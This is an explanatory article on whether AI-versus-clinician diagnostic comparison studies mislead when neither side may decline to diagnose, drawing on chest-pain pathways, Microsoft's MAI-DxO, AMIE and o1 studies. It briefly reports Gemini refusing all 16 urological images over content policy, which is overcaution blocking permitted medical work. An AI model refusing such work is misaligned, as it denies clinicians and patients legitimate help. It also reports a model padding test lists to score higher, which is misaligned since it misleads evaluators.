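# Do Comparisons of AI and Clinician Diagnosis Mislead When the AI Cannot Abstain?

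## What a diagnostic comparison measures and what it means to abstain

A diagnostic comparison study gives the same patient cases to clinicians and to an artificial intelligence (AI) system, and counts how often each names the right condition. The AI may be a program trained on one kind of image, such as mammograms, or a large language model, the kind of general text-producing system behind ChatGPT. Comparisons with language models have multiplied since 2023. *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models* (Shan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 of them, covering 4,762 cases and 19 models, mostly GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. The clinicians scored higher in 20 studies and the models in 10. None of the 30 used a model to diagnose patients in real time, but later work has come closer to clinical practice. In one test on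 real emergency cases, an OpenAI model often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

Studies that compare AI and clinician diagnosis usually impose a forced answer, which means that every case must receive a diagnosis. Doctors don't face this rule at work.

### One patient in the clinic and in the study

Suppose a 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department after two hours of chest pain, and her heart tracing is inconclusive. The doctor's first worry is a heart attack, and the main test is for troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood from damaged heart muscle. European guidelines recommend a "0/1-hour" pathway, in which staff measure troponin on arrival and again an hour later. *An international, stepped wedge, cluster-randomized trial investigating the 0/1-h algorithm* describes a version that rules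 out a heart attack if the first level is below 12 nanograms per litre and changes by less than 3 within the hour. A level of 52 or more, or a change of 5 or more, rules one in. The woman's level is 20, then 23, which fits neither group, so the pathway places her under observation. Her doctor can repeat the blood test, order a scan, call a cardiologist, keep her overnight or overrule the pathway. Even a patient with reassuring troponin levels should not go home until the doctor has excluded other dangerous causes, such as a blood clot in the lung or a tear in the aorta.

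Many patients end up in her position. Among 4,413 patients in *Identification of patients with suspected NSTE-ACS in the observe zone*, the pathway ruled out 2,306, ruled in 1,146 and left 961 (22%) under observation. Of those 961, 7.2% proved to have a heart attack. The observation group was larger in *Effectiveness of rapid rule-out strategy for acute coronary syndrome*, at half of all patients. According to *Development and Internal Validation of a Practical Model to Identify Observe Patients*, patients under observation often need admission and more tests, and their one-year survival is comparable to that of patients whom the pathway rules in.

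In a study, a researcher would write up the same woman's history, examination and first two blood results, and ask for the diagnosis. The doctor who would have said "repeat the troponin in two hours" would have to write down a disease instead. Some designs are less strict. Microsoft's *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* let the doctor or AI ask for findings and tests step by step, but still required a final diagnosis.

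### How a study scores the answers

Scoring needs a reference standard, the method researchers use to establish the true diagnosis, such as a biopsy or expert review after follow-up. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* explains that this used to be called the "gold standard", until doubts about the quality of these standards led researchers to change the name. In the studies that Shan and colleagues reviewed, the "standard answer" came from the final diagnosis in a medical record or published case report, from the people who had written the case, or from experienced specialists. These sources are not equally reliable. Someone who invents a case decides what the patient has, but a medical record can contain a mistake, and a study that relies on it will then mark a correct answer as wrong.

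Four counts are enough to measure diagnostic accuracy for a single disease. The table below shows them for 1,000 invented patients with chest pain and one reader, who could be a doctor or an AI.

| | Heart attack | No heart attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader answers "heart attack" | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Reader answers "no heart attack" | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease the reader correctly identifies, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease the reader correctly clears, here 810 of 900, also 90%. Predictive values are the shares of the reader's positive and negative answers that are correct. Of the 180 patients the reader diagnosed with a heart attack, 90 had one, so the positive predictive value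 is 50%. Of the 820 the reader cleared, 810 did not have one, so the negative predictive value is 98.8%.

Overall accuracy is 900 correct answers out of 1,000, or 90%. A reader who wrote "no heart attack" for every patient would also score 90% but would miss all 100 heart attacks. Studies of a single disease therefore report sensitivity and specificity separately.

Predictive values also shift with prevalence, while sensitivity and specificity are generally considered stable for a given test, as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* notes. *High-sensitivity cardiac troponin and the early rule out of myocardial infarction* describes groups of chest pain patients in which the prevalence of heart attack ranged from 2% to 32%. For the reader in the table, the positive predictive value would fall to 16% at a prevalence of 2% and rise to 81% at 32%.

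The table has no row for patients about whom the reader declines to answer. Adding one requires deciding whether those patients count as errors, as successes or not at all, and that choice can change every figure above.

When hundreds of diseases could explain the symptoms, researchers usually ask instead for a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of possible conditions. Top-one accuracy is the share of cases in which the first condition listed is correct. Top-ten accuracy is the share in which the correct diagnosis is among the first ten. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) used both measures to test AMIE, a Google language model built for diagnostic reasoning, on 302 difficult published cases. AMIE listed the correct diagnosis first in 29.2% of cases and among its first ten in 59.1%. Clinicians working without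 help scored 15.9% and 33.6%. Their lists were shorter, with a median of six entries, but AMIE still scored 59.4% when the researchers cut its list to the clinician's length on each case, so the difference in list length does not explain the gap.

The model may lead on one measure and trail on the other. In one of the studies that Shan and colleagues reviewed, with 104 published eye cases, the model trailed the ophthalmology residents on first diagnoses, 59.6% to 60.6%, but led them on lists of three, 76% to 65.4%. The first difference is about one case, so the reversal itself means little. A list lets the model or clinician hedge, which softens the forced answer a little, but it gives them no way to choose to wait for another blood result, as the doctor of the woman with chest pain wanted to do.

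### Reasons for not answering

Abstention means declining, for any reason, to diagnose a case. The reason matters because different reasons require different next steps.

Sometimes the information needed to classify a patient is missing. The chest pain study with 4,413 classified patients had enrolled 6,789, but the pathway could not classify the other 2,376 because blood values were missing. Greater diagnostic skill cannot replace a missing value, so the remedy is to obtain it.

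An unreadable image poses a similar problem, but the remedy is to take another picture. IDx-DR, an AI that examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, has a separate component that checks image quality. If the photographs are still poor after several attempts, it returns "insufficient image quality" instead of a result, as Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. Such checks can fail. RetinaLyze, another eye-screening program, has a grey output for poor images. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026) found that it flagged none of the images from Danish general practices, although human quality checkers judged 18.6% of them ungradable, so the program in effect guessed on those images.

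Two further reasons to abstain come from machine learning, where researchers have studied the "reject option" since at least 1970. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish novelty rejection from ambiguity rejection. Novelty rejection applies when a case is too unlike the training data, such as a rare tumour that the data did not include. Ambiguity rejection applies when the case is of a familiar type but the model cannot reliably tell the possible answers apart. More training data may not resolve the ambiguity. If some patients with and without a heart attack have identical blood results, no model can tell them apart from those results alone.

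An ambiguity rule often uses a confidence threshold. The model assigns a probability to each possible diagnosis and abstains if the highest one is below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, a model that assigns 0.7 to heart attack and 0.3 to muscle strain gives no answer. Raising the threshold generally reduces errors among the answered cases but leaves more cases unanswered. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes this as a trade-off that designers have to balance. The rule also depends on the probabilities being reliable. A model can assign 95% probability to a diagnosis even when the patient has a disease that was absent from its training data, so novelty needs a separate check.

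Finally, a model may abstain for reasons unrelated to the patient. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes safety rules and human values among the grounds on which a language model should abstain, and such rules can block medical questions entirely. *An Exploratory Study* (Yudovich, Mainer and colleagues, 2026) tested four public chatbots on 16 urological images. Google's Gemini declined all 16 and Microsoft's Copilot declined four, each time with a message about content policy. These refusals are not evidence that the images were hard or that the models could not have read them.

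A count of abstentions mixes all of this together and does not show whether the model abstained on the cases it would have got wrong. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) makes this point about a related task, grading answers to clinical questions, in which physicians and language models used an "abstain" label differently. Offering the label may not be enough either. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that language models often pick a wrong answer when they could decline.

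### Abstention, deferral and referral

Deferral is abstention by an AI that passes the case to a clinician. Referral is a clinician's decision to send the patient to another clinician or service. Gemini's refusals were abstentions but not deferrals, because no one had been assigned to receive the images. An "insufficient image quality" message becomes a deferral only if the clinic has arranged for an eye specialist to see the patient. Researchers use these terms inconsistently. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) uses "decision referral" for an AI passing uncertain mammograms to a radiologist, which is deferral as defined here.

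Observation is slightly different. The doctor who keeps the woman with chest pain overnight has abstained from a diagnosis for now, but has also made a decision about her care. A study that records only diagnoses leaves out that decision, whether it was good or bad.

### How a forced answer can change the ranking

The question is whether the side that scores higher when clinicians and AI must diagnose every case would still score higher if each could decline cases and pass them on, as they could in practice. There are three possible answers.

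Forcing an answer can make the AI look better than it is if it takes away options that clinicians use well. The chest pain pathway shows roughly how large the effect is. *Association of accompanying dyspnoea with diagnosis and outcome of patients* reports on 2,286 patients with chest discomfort and shortness of breath. The pathway ruled out 1,276, ruled in 428 and left 582 under observation, 18% of whom had a heart attack. Its sensitivity was 99.3% and its specificity 95.2%. Both figures depend on the observation group, because a patient under observation counts neither as a missed heart attack nor as a false alarm. The percentages imply that about 448 of the patients had a heart attack, with 340 in the rule-in group, 105 under observation and 3 in the rule-out group.

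Suppose a study had demanded a yes or no after one hour. Answering "no" for all 582 patients in the middle group would cut sensitivity to 340 of 448, or 76%. Answering "yes" for all of them would cut specificity to about 69%. A good doctor would sort these patients better than either blanket rule, though surely not well enough to keep both original figures. An AI with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity could therefore look strong beside a doctor who has to guess, but rather ordinary beside one who can wait. Waiting does take up beds and staff, and clinicians still have to find the 105 heart attacks among the 582 patients. Other restrictions on doctors can also make an AI look better by comparison. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, in *AI vs doctors*, object that the physicians in Microsoft's study had no access to textbooks or colleagues.

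Requiring an answer on every case can also understate the AI's value, if the model has to guess at its worst cases when it could have handed them over. Leibig and colleagues tested one mammogram model both ways. When it had to decide every exam from two screening sites not used in training, its sensitivity was 84.6% and its specificity 91.3%, below the radiologists' 87.2% and 93.4%. They then set two thresholds so that the model decided only the exams it confidently scored as normal or suspicious, and a radiologist's original reading was used for the rest. This combination beat the radiologist alone by 2.6 percentage points on sensitivity and 1.0 on specificity. Anyone who saw only the first comparison would have concluded that the model had little to offer. The second result is for the model and a radiologist together, so it doesn't show that the AI alone is better at reading all mammograms.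 It also comes from a simulation on past exams, with funding from Vara, which employed several of the researchers.

Allowing abstention may also leave the ranking unchanged. AMIE led the unaided clinicians by 25.5 percentage points on top-ten accuracy. If both sides had abstained on the same cases, they would have had to drop more than a quarter of all cases to reverse the order. Dropping just over a quarter would have been enough only if AMIE had been right, and the clinicians wrong, on nearly every dropped case. A lead of two or three points could be reversed by dropping far fewer cases. This argument doesn't hold if the two sides abstain on different cases, because each score then describes a different group of patients.

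Which of these applies depends partly on whether the AI could abstain and whether the researchers let it, and published systems differ on both. McDuff and colleagues report no way for AMIE to decline a case. The mammogram model could defer, but the researchers did not let it do so in its standalone test. Some chest pain software keeps a middle group by design. CoDE-ACS, described in *Machine learning for diagnosis of myocardial infarction using cardiac troponin concentrations*, turns blood results and clinical details into a score from 0 to 100. On arrival, it places 61% of patients in a low-probability group and 10% in a high-probability group, leaving 29% in between.

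In other studies the AI did abstain, and the researchers removed those cases. IDx-DR returned "insufficient image quality" for 33 of the 852 patients in its main trial who had a reference diagnosis. Abràmoff and colleagues reported that number but calculated sensitivity and specificity without the 33, ten of whom had the disease. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* (Grzybowski, Brona and colleagues, 2024) compared IDx-DR with a rival, RetCAD, after excluding 107 patients for poor image quality. Of these, 105 were excluded because one of the two programs had rejected their photographs. The study's accuracy figures therefore apply only to patients whose images both programs accepted.

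## Choosing the clinicians and what they are allowed to do

A fair comparison compares the AI with whoever would otherwise do the job, working with their usual tools and colleagues. The right comparator therefore depends on whether the AI would replace a clinician, clear the patients least likely to be ill, give a clinician a second opinion or advise patients at home. Researchers writing in *Nature Medicine* want standardized tests built around specific clinical tasks before hospitals use these systems, according to GMJ News' *Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (2026).

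### Who would do the job without the AI

| The AI's job | Fair comparator | Tools and colleagues the comparator should have |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a clinician | The clinician or team who makes the diagnosis now | Patient records, reference works, further tests, colleagues and referral |
| Clear low-risk cases | The clinician or pathway that clears them now | The same information as the AI, and the option to keep other patients for more tests |
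| Give a second opinion | Similar clinicians without the AI, ideally including some who consult a colleague | Everything they normally use |
| Advise patients | Patients making the same decision without the AI | Web searches, family, a pharmacist, a nurse's phone line or their own doctor |

If an AI is meant to replace clinicians, it may need to be compared with more than one of them. A family doctor who suspects a rare cancer refers the patient to a cancer specialist, who orders the biopsy and makes the diagnosis. An AI that goes from first symptoms to final diagnosis does the work of both doctors, so a study that compares it with the family doctor alone leaves out the specialist's contribution.

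If the AI's job is to clear low-risk patients, its answers on everyone else matter much less. The reader in the earlier table of 1,000 chest pain patients cleared 820 people and missed 10 heart attacks, with an overall accuracy of 90%. Suppose an AI clears 500 patients and misses one heart attack, then gets 350 of the other 500 right when the study forces it to answer. It loses the comparison on overall accuracy, at 84.9%, but only 0.2% of the patients it cleared had a heart attack, compared with 1.2% of those the reader cleared. The reader should be allowed to abstain too, because a doctor who had to clear only the 500 patients they felt surest about might also miss just one.

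A patient at home has to notice symptoms, decide which to mention and choose whether to call an ambulance, book an appointment or wait. An AI that does well on findings a doctor has already written down may do much worse on a patient's own description. The fair test is to give some patients the AI, let others decide as they normally would, and compare what the two groups do.

### Doctors working alone on difficult cases

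The best-known recent comparison is Microsoft's study of its own Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One role keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases, and another picks the tests that would best separate them. The other three challenge the leading diagnosis, watch the cost, and check the panel's work for errors. The study first appeared in June 2025 as a preprint (not yet peer reviewed) titled *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. *Science* published a later version on 22 October 2026, with more cases and a higher score for the doctors.

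The preprint used 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. They come from conferences where hospital experts work through a puzzling case, so they are much harder than the cases doctors see on a normal day. The doctor or AI first received two or three sentences about the patient. One case began with a 52-year-old man in Argentina who had fever, cloudy patches on a lung scan and dangerously low oxygen. The doctor or AI could then ask about the patient's history or examination, order a test or give a final diagnosis.

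A second language model, the "Gatekeeper", had the full case file and answered the requests, but refused vague ones. It made up plausible results for requested tests that the published case did not mention, because in early trials the reply "Not Available" had hinted that the request was not leading toward the diagnosis. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's responses and flagged eight as possible problems, but agreed that none had given away the diagnosis.

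The researchers also priced each investigation. A round of questions counted as one visit and cost $300. Software matched each test to a US billing code and took its price from a large health system's 2023 list. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitizer. MAI-DxO asked about this before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, investigated a possible reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431.

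Another language model scored the final diagnosis on a five-point scale by comparing it with the published one. A score of four or five counted as correct. A four meant that the main disease was right and that any missing detail would leave the patient's care largely unchanged. Physicians checked the model's scores for 112 diagnoses and disagreed with five, usually because they thought the scoring too strict.

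The clinicians were 21 physicians from the US and UK with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They saw only the 56 newest cases, and the researchers asked them to finish as many as they could. Together they gave 764 diagnoses, spending an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. They could order as many tests as they liked, but they could consult only the Gatekeeper, not search engines, language models or other outside sources.

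Neither side could end a case without a diagnosis. MAI-DxO had a certainty threshold, but if the panel fell short of it, the panel asked another question or ordered another test instead of abstaining. The scoring gave no credit for choosing the right specialist and no extra penalty for a confident wrong guess. The *Science* version appears to have kept the requirement to give a diagnosis. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) describes the same sequence of requests followed by a final diagnosis and mentions no way to decline.

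The main results changed between the two versions, as the table shows. The *Science* figures are those that ICT&health reports.

| | Preprint, 2025 | *Science*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 304 published cases | The same number of published cases, plus 325 emergency department admission records |
| Could the doctors consult references on the published cases? | No | Yes, for the score shown here |
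| MAI-DxO, published cases | 79.9% at a low-cost setting, 85.5% at its most accurate | 83.2% |
| Doctors, published cases | 19.9% | 36.1% |
| MAI-DxO, emergency cases | Not included | 80.3% |
| Doctors, emergency cases | Not included | 46.8% |

In the preprint, the doctors' investigations cost an average of $2,963 per case. MAI-DxO's cost $2,396 at its low-cost setting but $7,184 at its most accurate, more than twice the doctors' figure. For the *Science* version, Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that investigations cost less when the orchestrator planned them.

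The preprint scored the AI on all 304 cases and the doctors on only 56. This difference doesn't explain the AI's lead, since the AI systems tended to do better on those 56 cases than on the full set. The underlying models matter more. The preprint's main results used o3, while the best results in *Science* came from OpenAI's newer GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to the Ukrainian news article *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026). Much of the improvement came from these stronger models, and the orchestrator added some more.

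### How much the ban on references mattered

The ban in the preprint makes sense because the researchers wanted to know how well physicians diagnose from their own knowledge. The *New England Journal of Medicine* cases are online, so a doctor with a search engine could have found the answer. Some search engines also show AI-written summaries, so the study could have ended up measuring other AI systems along with the doctors.

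Banning doctors from looking things up makes less sense for a claim about medical care. Carvalho and colleagues objected to the ban because doctors do look things up when a patient puzzles them. The ban also left the AI with an advantage. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, very likely including a good deal of medical literature, so a model starts the case with much of what a doctor would have looked up.

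The *Science* version gives a rough idea of the effect of allowing references. Its general physicians, whom Reuters describes as "using textbooks and the internet", scored 36.1%, compared with 19.9% for the doctors in the preprint. *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* (Yesil, 2026) gives a range of 22% to 36% for the generalists in the *Science* version. It doesn't explain the range, but the lower figure may be for doctors working without references.

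MAI-DxO scored 83.2%, so a rise in the doctors' score from 19.9% to 36.1% would shrink its lead from about 63 percentage points to 47. References would then account for roughly a quarter of the lead, though this is only an estimate because the two versions may have used different doctors or cases. Some doctors with internet access may also have come across the published case, which would make references look more useful than they would be for a new patient. Even so, the ban on references seems to have exaggerated a lead that the AI would still have had without it.

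The worry about looking up answers also applies to the AI, which may have seen published cases in its training data. In the preprint, the researchers held back the 56 newest cases partly because most of them had appeared after the models' training data ended. This protection weakens as newer models replace o3, because their training data may include later material. The emergency records provide a check because they did not come from a journal's published puzzles. MAI-DxO still led on them, but by 33.5 points instead of 47.

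### How much the ban on referral mattered

Even with access to references, a generalist would not try to solve most of these cases alone, which is a larger objection. The preprint largely concedes this, giving the example of a complex undiagnosed cancer, where a primary care physician would form some initial ideas and then refer the patient to a specialist. It also raises the question of whether researchers should compare such systems with individual physicians or with hospital teams. The *Science* version did not settle the matter. As Сизов points out, specialists or teams usually handle cases this complex, and the comparison included neither.

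An example with invented numbers shows how much referral could change the result. Suppose a generalist is forced to answer 100 of the published cases and gets 36 right, close to the 36.1% in *Science*. The generalist feels confident about 30 of them and gets 21 of those right. The other 15 correct answers are lucky or half-informed guesses among the remaining 70 cases. If the generalist could refer those 70 patients instead, and specialists diagnosed 60% of them correctly, the specialists would add 42 correct answers to the generalist's 21, and the total would rise from 36 to 63. To match the AI's 83, the specialists would have to get 62 of the 70 right, or 89%.

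So referral could close more than half of the gap even if the specialists were well short of perfect, but they would have to be very good to close all of it. Microsoft's study did not test any specialists, so it can't show how good they would be. The result also depends on which patients the generalist refers. In this example, the nine patients whom the generalist confidently misdiagnosed never reach a specialist.

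This arithmetic leaves out the delay and expense of referral. The patient may wait weeks for an appointment, pay for another visit and repeat some of the tests. A fair comparison would count these against the doctors, just as Microsoft counted the price of tests. An AI that gave its answer on the first day could be worth having even if the specialists eventually matched its accuracy.

A lone generalist is the right comparator for a remote clinic with no specialist within reach, where referral may not be realistic. The preprint names remote and under-resourced settings as places where its results suggest possible gains. But its simulation is too generous for such a clinic, because it let both the doctors and the AI order any scan, biopsy or laboratory test and get the result at once. A clinic without specialists may well lack a scanner too. The preprint acknowledges that a practical system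 would have to consider which tests are available locally and how long the results take. A fair study for this setting would limit both the doctor and the AI to the clinic's own equipment, and let the doctor use a textbook and a phone.

The preprint also mentions smartphone tools for patients as a distant possibility. The study offers little evidence for that use, because the Gatekeeper replied in clinical language from a complete hospital record, which a patient at home could not do.

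In Microsoft's study, which used very difficult cases, made every test available and required a diagnosis, MAI-DxO named the disease far more often than generalists working alone. This result doesn't show that replacing the usual chain of generalist, specialist and hospital team with MAI-DxO would lead to more correct diagnoses.

### Doctors who keep their tools

An AI that gives second opinions needs a different kind of study, in which doctors work as they normally do and some also have the AI. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports such a study of 70 US physicians, almost all in internal medicine, of whom 39 were still in specialist training. Each had an hour to work through up to six vignettes, which are written cases with the relevant findings already selected. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning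 with the doctor's, point out disagreements and discuss them. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft co-wrote both this paper and the orchestrator preprint.

The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to two groups. The 27 doctors in the "AI first" group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The 43 in the "AI second" group began with conventional resources such as Google, PubMed (a research database) and UpToDate (a clinical reference). They wrote down their answers, showed them to the AI and then kept or revised them.

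Doctors with conventional resources scored 75%. The AI-first group scored 85% and the AI-second group 82%. Both improvements were larger than chance would easily explain, with plausible ranges of 4.7 to 15 points for AI first and 4.0 to 9.6 for AI second. The three-point difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, because the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points.

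These percentages are shares of the points available, not shares of patients correctly diagnosed. Two physicians graded each case out of 19 points. Most of the points were for plausible diagnoses and the evidence for and against each of them, and the final diagnosis was worth two. A doctor could get the final diagnosis completely wrong and still score 17 out of 19, or 89%. The cases and the scoring both differed from those in Microsoft's study, so this trial's 75% and that study's 36.1% don't show that doctors do twice as well when they have their usual tools.

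However, the grading was closer to practice in one respect, because doctors could propose up to three next steps and earn up to two points for them. The doctor who wanted to repeat a troponin test would have got some credit for saying so. Doctors still had to choose a final diagnosis.

The 75% figure also has a weakness. Everett and colleagues took it from the AI-second group's own first answers, which those doctors knew they could revise, rather than from a separate group that never used the AI. Some of the rise from 75% to 82% may have come from looking at the case again. Asking a third group to review its answers without the AI would have shown how much. The AI-first result is less exposed to this problem because it compares different doctors, but its baseline still consists of answers that doctors knew they could revise.

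The AI working alone scored between 87% and 90%, depending on which of the paper's figures is used. A study comparing it only with doctors using conventional resources would have shown the AI ahead by at least 12 points. Its difference from doctors who also had the AI was small enough to be due to chance. An earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, which used the same cases and scoring, had found no significant benefit when doctors used an ordinary chatbot, even though the chatbot alone scored much higher than they did. Everett and colleagues credit their doctors' improvement to their system's design. This is plausible, but their doctors were also more used to such tools. In their trial, 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier one.

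With the AI, the AI-second group's combined score for final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. The AI's second opinion was not always independent of the doctor's, which limits its use when the doctor is wrong. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had answered first, but only 3% of the time when the AI had gone first. The doctor's answers seem to have influenced the model even though the researchers had told it to disregard them.

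The trial did not include doctors who asked a colleague. A doctor working a night shift alone may have only the AI for a second opinion, and in that case the trial's comparison is close to the right one. In a hospital where a colleague is usually available, a fair trial would also have to test the AI's advice against the colleague's.

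## Choosing the cases: written vignettes, medical records or live patients

After choosing the clinicians, researchers need cases for them and the AI to diagnose. They can write vignettes, take hospital records, or have the clinicians and the AI question live patients. Most choose vignettes or records, which are cheaper and put no patient at risk. But someone else has already removed many of the reasons to abstain before the clinician or the AI sees such a case.

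### What someone else has already done

When the 58-year-old woman with chest pain arrives, she may call it "pressure" or blame her lunch, and she may not mention her brother's heart attack unless someone asks about her family. The doctor has to find out what matters, examine her and choose the tests. At this stage the doctor has good reasons not to name a disease, because facts are missing, her symptoms fit several conditions, and she may never receive a diagnosis.

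Her medical record contains what a clinician chose to write down after doing this work. If nobody noted whether the pain gets worse when she breathes in, a doctor reading the record later can't ask her. But the record may include the clinician's suspicions, which are a strong hint. Researchers also tend to pick patients with complete records and a settled final diagnosis, which leaves out patients with missing facts or unexplained pain.

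Whoever writes a vignette knows the answer, includes the findings that lead to it and leaves out most of the rest. Readers can therefore assume that there is a diagnosis and that the vignette contains enough information to find it. They have little reason to ask for another test, and "we may never find a cause" is always the wrong answer.

Leaving out patients who never get a diagnosis could change whether the AI or the doctor scores higher. Suppose, as an invented example, that 450 patients come to an emergency department. Doctors eventually diagnose 250 of them, and the other 200 recover without anyone finding the cause. In a study of only the 250, the AI gets 200 right (80%) and a doctor gets 175 right (70%). A second study includes all 450 and counts "no clear cause, come back if it gets worse" as the right answer for the other 200. If the doctor gives that answer for 150 of them and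 the AI for only 40, the doctor is right about 325 of the 450 patients (72%) and the AI about 240 (53%). An AI built to abstain might do better than the doctor on these 200 patients, but a study that leaves them out can't show this.

### Cases in the older studies

Of the 30 studies that Shan and colleagues reviewed, 16 used written cases from published reports or from the researchers themselves. Thirteen used patient records, and the source of the cases in the remaining study is unclear. The reviewers rated 20 of the 30 at high risk of bias, mainly because the diagnoses were already known. Many of the studies were small, and one had only six cases. The best model's accuracy on the main diagnosis ranged from 25% to 97.8%, too widely for an average to mean much.

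In that review, clinicians did better overall than models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models do much better on written cases, but vignette scores don't measure how well a model diagnoses the patients whom vignettes leave out.

A vignette that supplies every finding also tests only the end of the diagnostic process. Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026) reports that researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, tested 21 language models on the whole process. The models were much better at reaching a final diagnosis than at reasoning early on, when a patient has a vague complaint and many diseases are possible. That is also when a doctor has most reason to hold off on a diagnosis.

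### Six experiments with OpenAI's o1 models

The most thorough recent comparison, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026), uses both vignettes and records. Five of its six experiments tested o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1 model, on vignettes. The sixth tested o1 itself on the records of emergency patients. OpenAI has since replaced both models with stronger ones.

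| Cases | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 143 published *New England Journal of Medicine* cases | List possible diagnoses and choose the next test | o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of cases and put it first in 52%. It chose the right test in 87.5% of 136 cases. |
| 20 virtual patients from a teaching program, each in four stages | Explain the reasoning in writing | o1-preview earned a perfect score on 78 of 80 answers, senior physicians on 28 of 80 and trainees on 16 of 72. |
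| Five "Grey Matters" vignettes | Decide how to manage the patient | The median score was 89% for o1-preview, 41% for physicians with GPT-4 and 34% for physicians with their usual resources. |
| Six unpublished "landmark" vignettes | Give diagnoses, evidence and next steps | The median score was 97% for o1-preview, 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for physicians with their usual resources. |
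| Five primary care vignettes | Estimate the chance of disease before and after a test | o1-preview did about as well as GPT-4. The estimates of 553 clinicians varied much more. |
| Records of 76 emergency patients | List up to five diagnoses at three points in time | o1 led both physicians, by most at the start. |

Some of these leads are less certain than others. On the six landmark vignettes, which Everett and colleagues also used in their trial of AI second opinions, o1-preview's lead over physicians with their usual resources could be due to chance, since the plausible range for the difference ran from just below zero to 41 percentage points. For the virtual patients, the researchers also counted how many of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss appeared on each list. o1-preview typically included 92% of them, which was not significantly more than the physicians did.

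The model may also have seen the published cases during training. Brodeur and colleagues checked by comparing cases from before and after the training data ended. The model scored 79.8% on the older cases and 73.5% on the newer ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Memorization therefore doesn't seem to explain much of the result, although the test can't rule it out.

### Whether the scoring rewards long lists

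In a letter to *Science*, reprinted in Allen Li's *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, Li argues that the scoring favoured long answers. Li mainly questions the widely quoted gap of 89% to 34% on the Grey Matters vignettes. One question, about a patient losing weight without trying, offered 19 points across 22 items and deducted none for needless tests. A scan of the abdomen and pelvis earned one point, the same as checking whether the patient had trouble getting enough food. Li found a similar problem in the published cases. For a patient with Crohn's disease, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, and the graders still rated the plan "helpful".

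Suppose a checklist gives one point for each of 19 useful tests. A doctor orders seven tests, all useful, and scores 37%. An AI lists 30 tests, of which 17 are useful, and scores 89%. Deducting half a point for each needless test would take 6.5 points from the AI and lower its score to 55%. Deducting a full point for each would lower it to 21%, below the doctor's score. Some penalty seems right, because a needless biopsy hurts the patient and costs money, but researchers would have to decide its size.

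Li's criticism is strongest for the management checklist. It is weaker for the published cases, because o1-preview also beat a group of physicians when only the first diagnosis counted, and a longer list can't improve that score. AMIE likewise kept its lead when McDuff and colleagues shortened its lists. In the emergency experiment, the researchers limited everyone to five diagnoses and counted a correct or very close diagnosis anywhere among them, although Li describes o1's score as the share of patients for whom it listed the right diagnosis first.

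Li also objects that five of the six experiments took the physicians' scores from earlier studies. Different people had graded those answers, perhaps more strictly. Stricter grading could explain part of the 55-point gap on the Grey Matters cases, though hardly all of it, since the AI and the physicians answered the same questions.

Brodeur and colleagues concede that cases tidied up by clinicians may overstate how well AI would do on messier data, and that o1-preview did not clearly improve on earlier models in every test. Their preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), had claimed "superhuman" performance in every experiment, but the *Science* version dropped the word.

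*Science* published the paper with a commentary by Hopkins and Cornelisse, *AI can reason like a physician—what comes next?* Li quotes their warning that "passing examinations is not the same as being a doctor" and that real clinical tasks are a much harder test. The emergency experiment is the part of the study closest to a real clinical task.

### The 76 emergency patients

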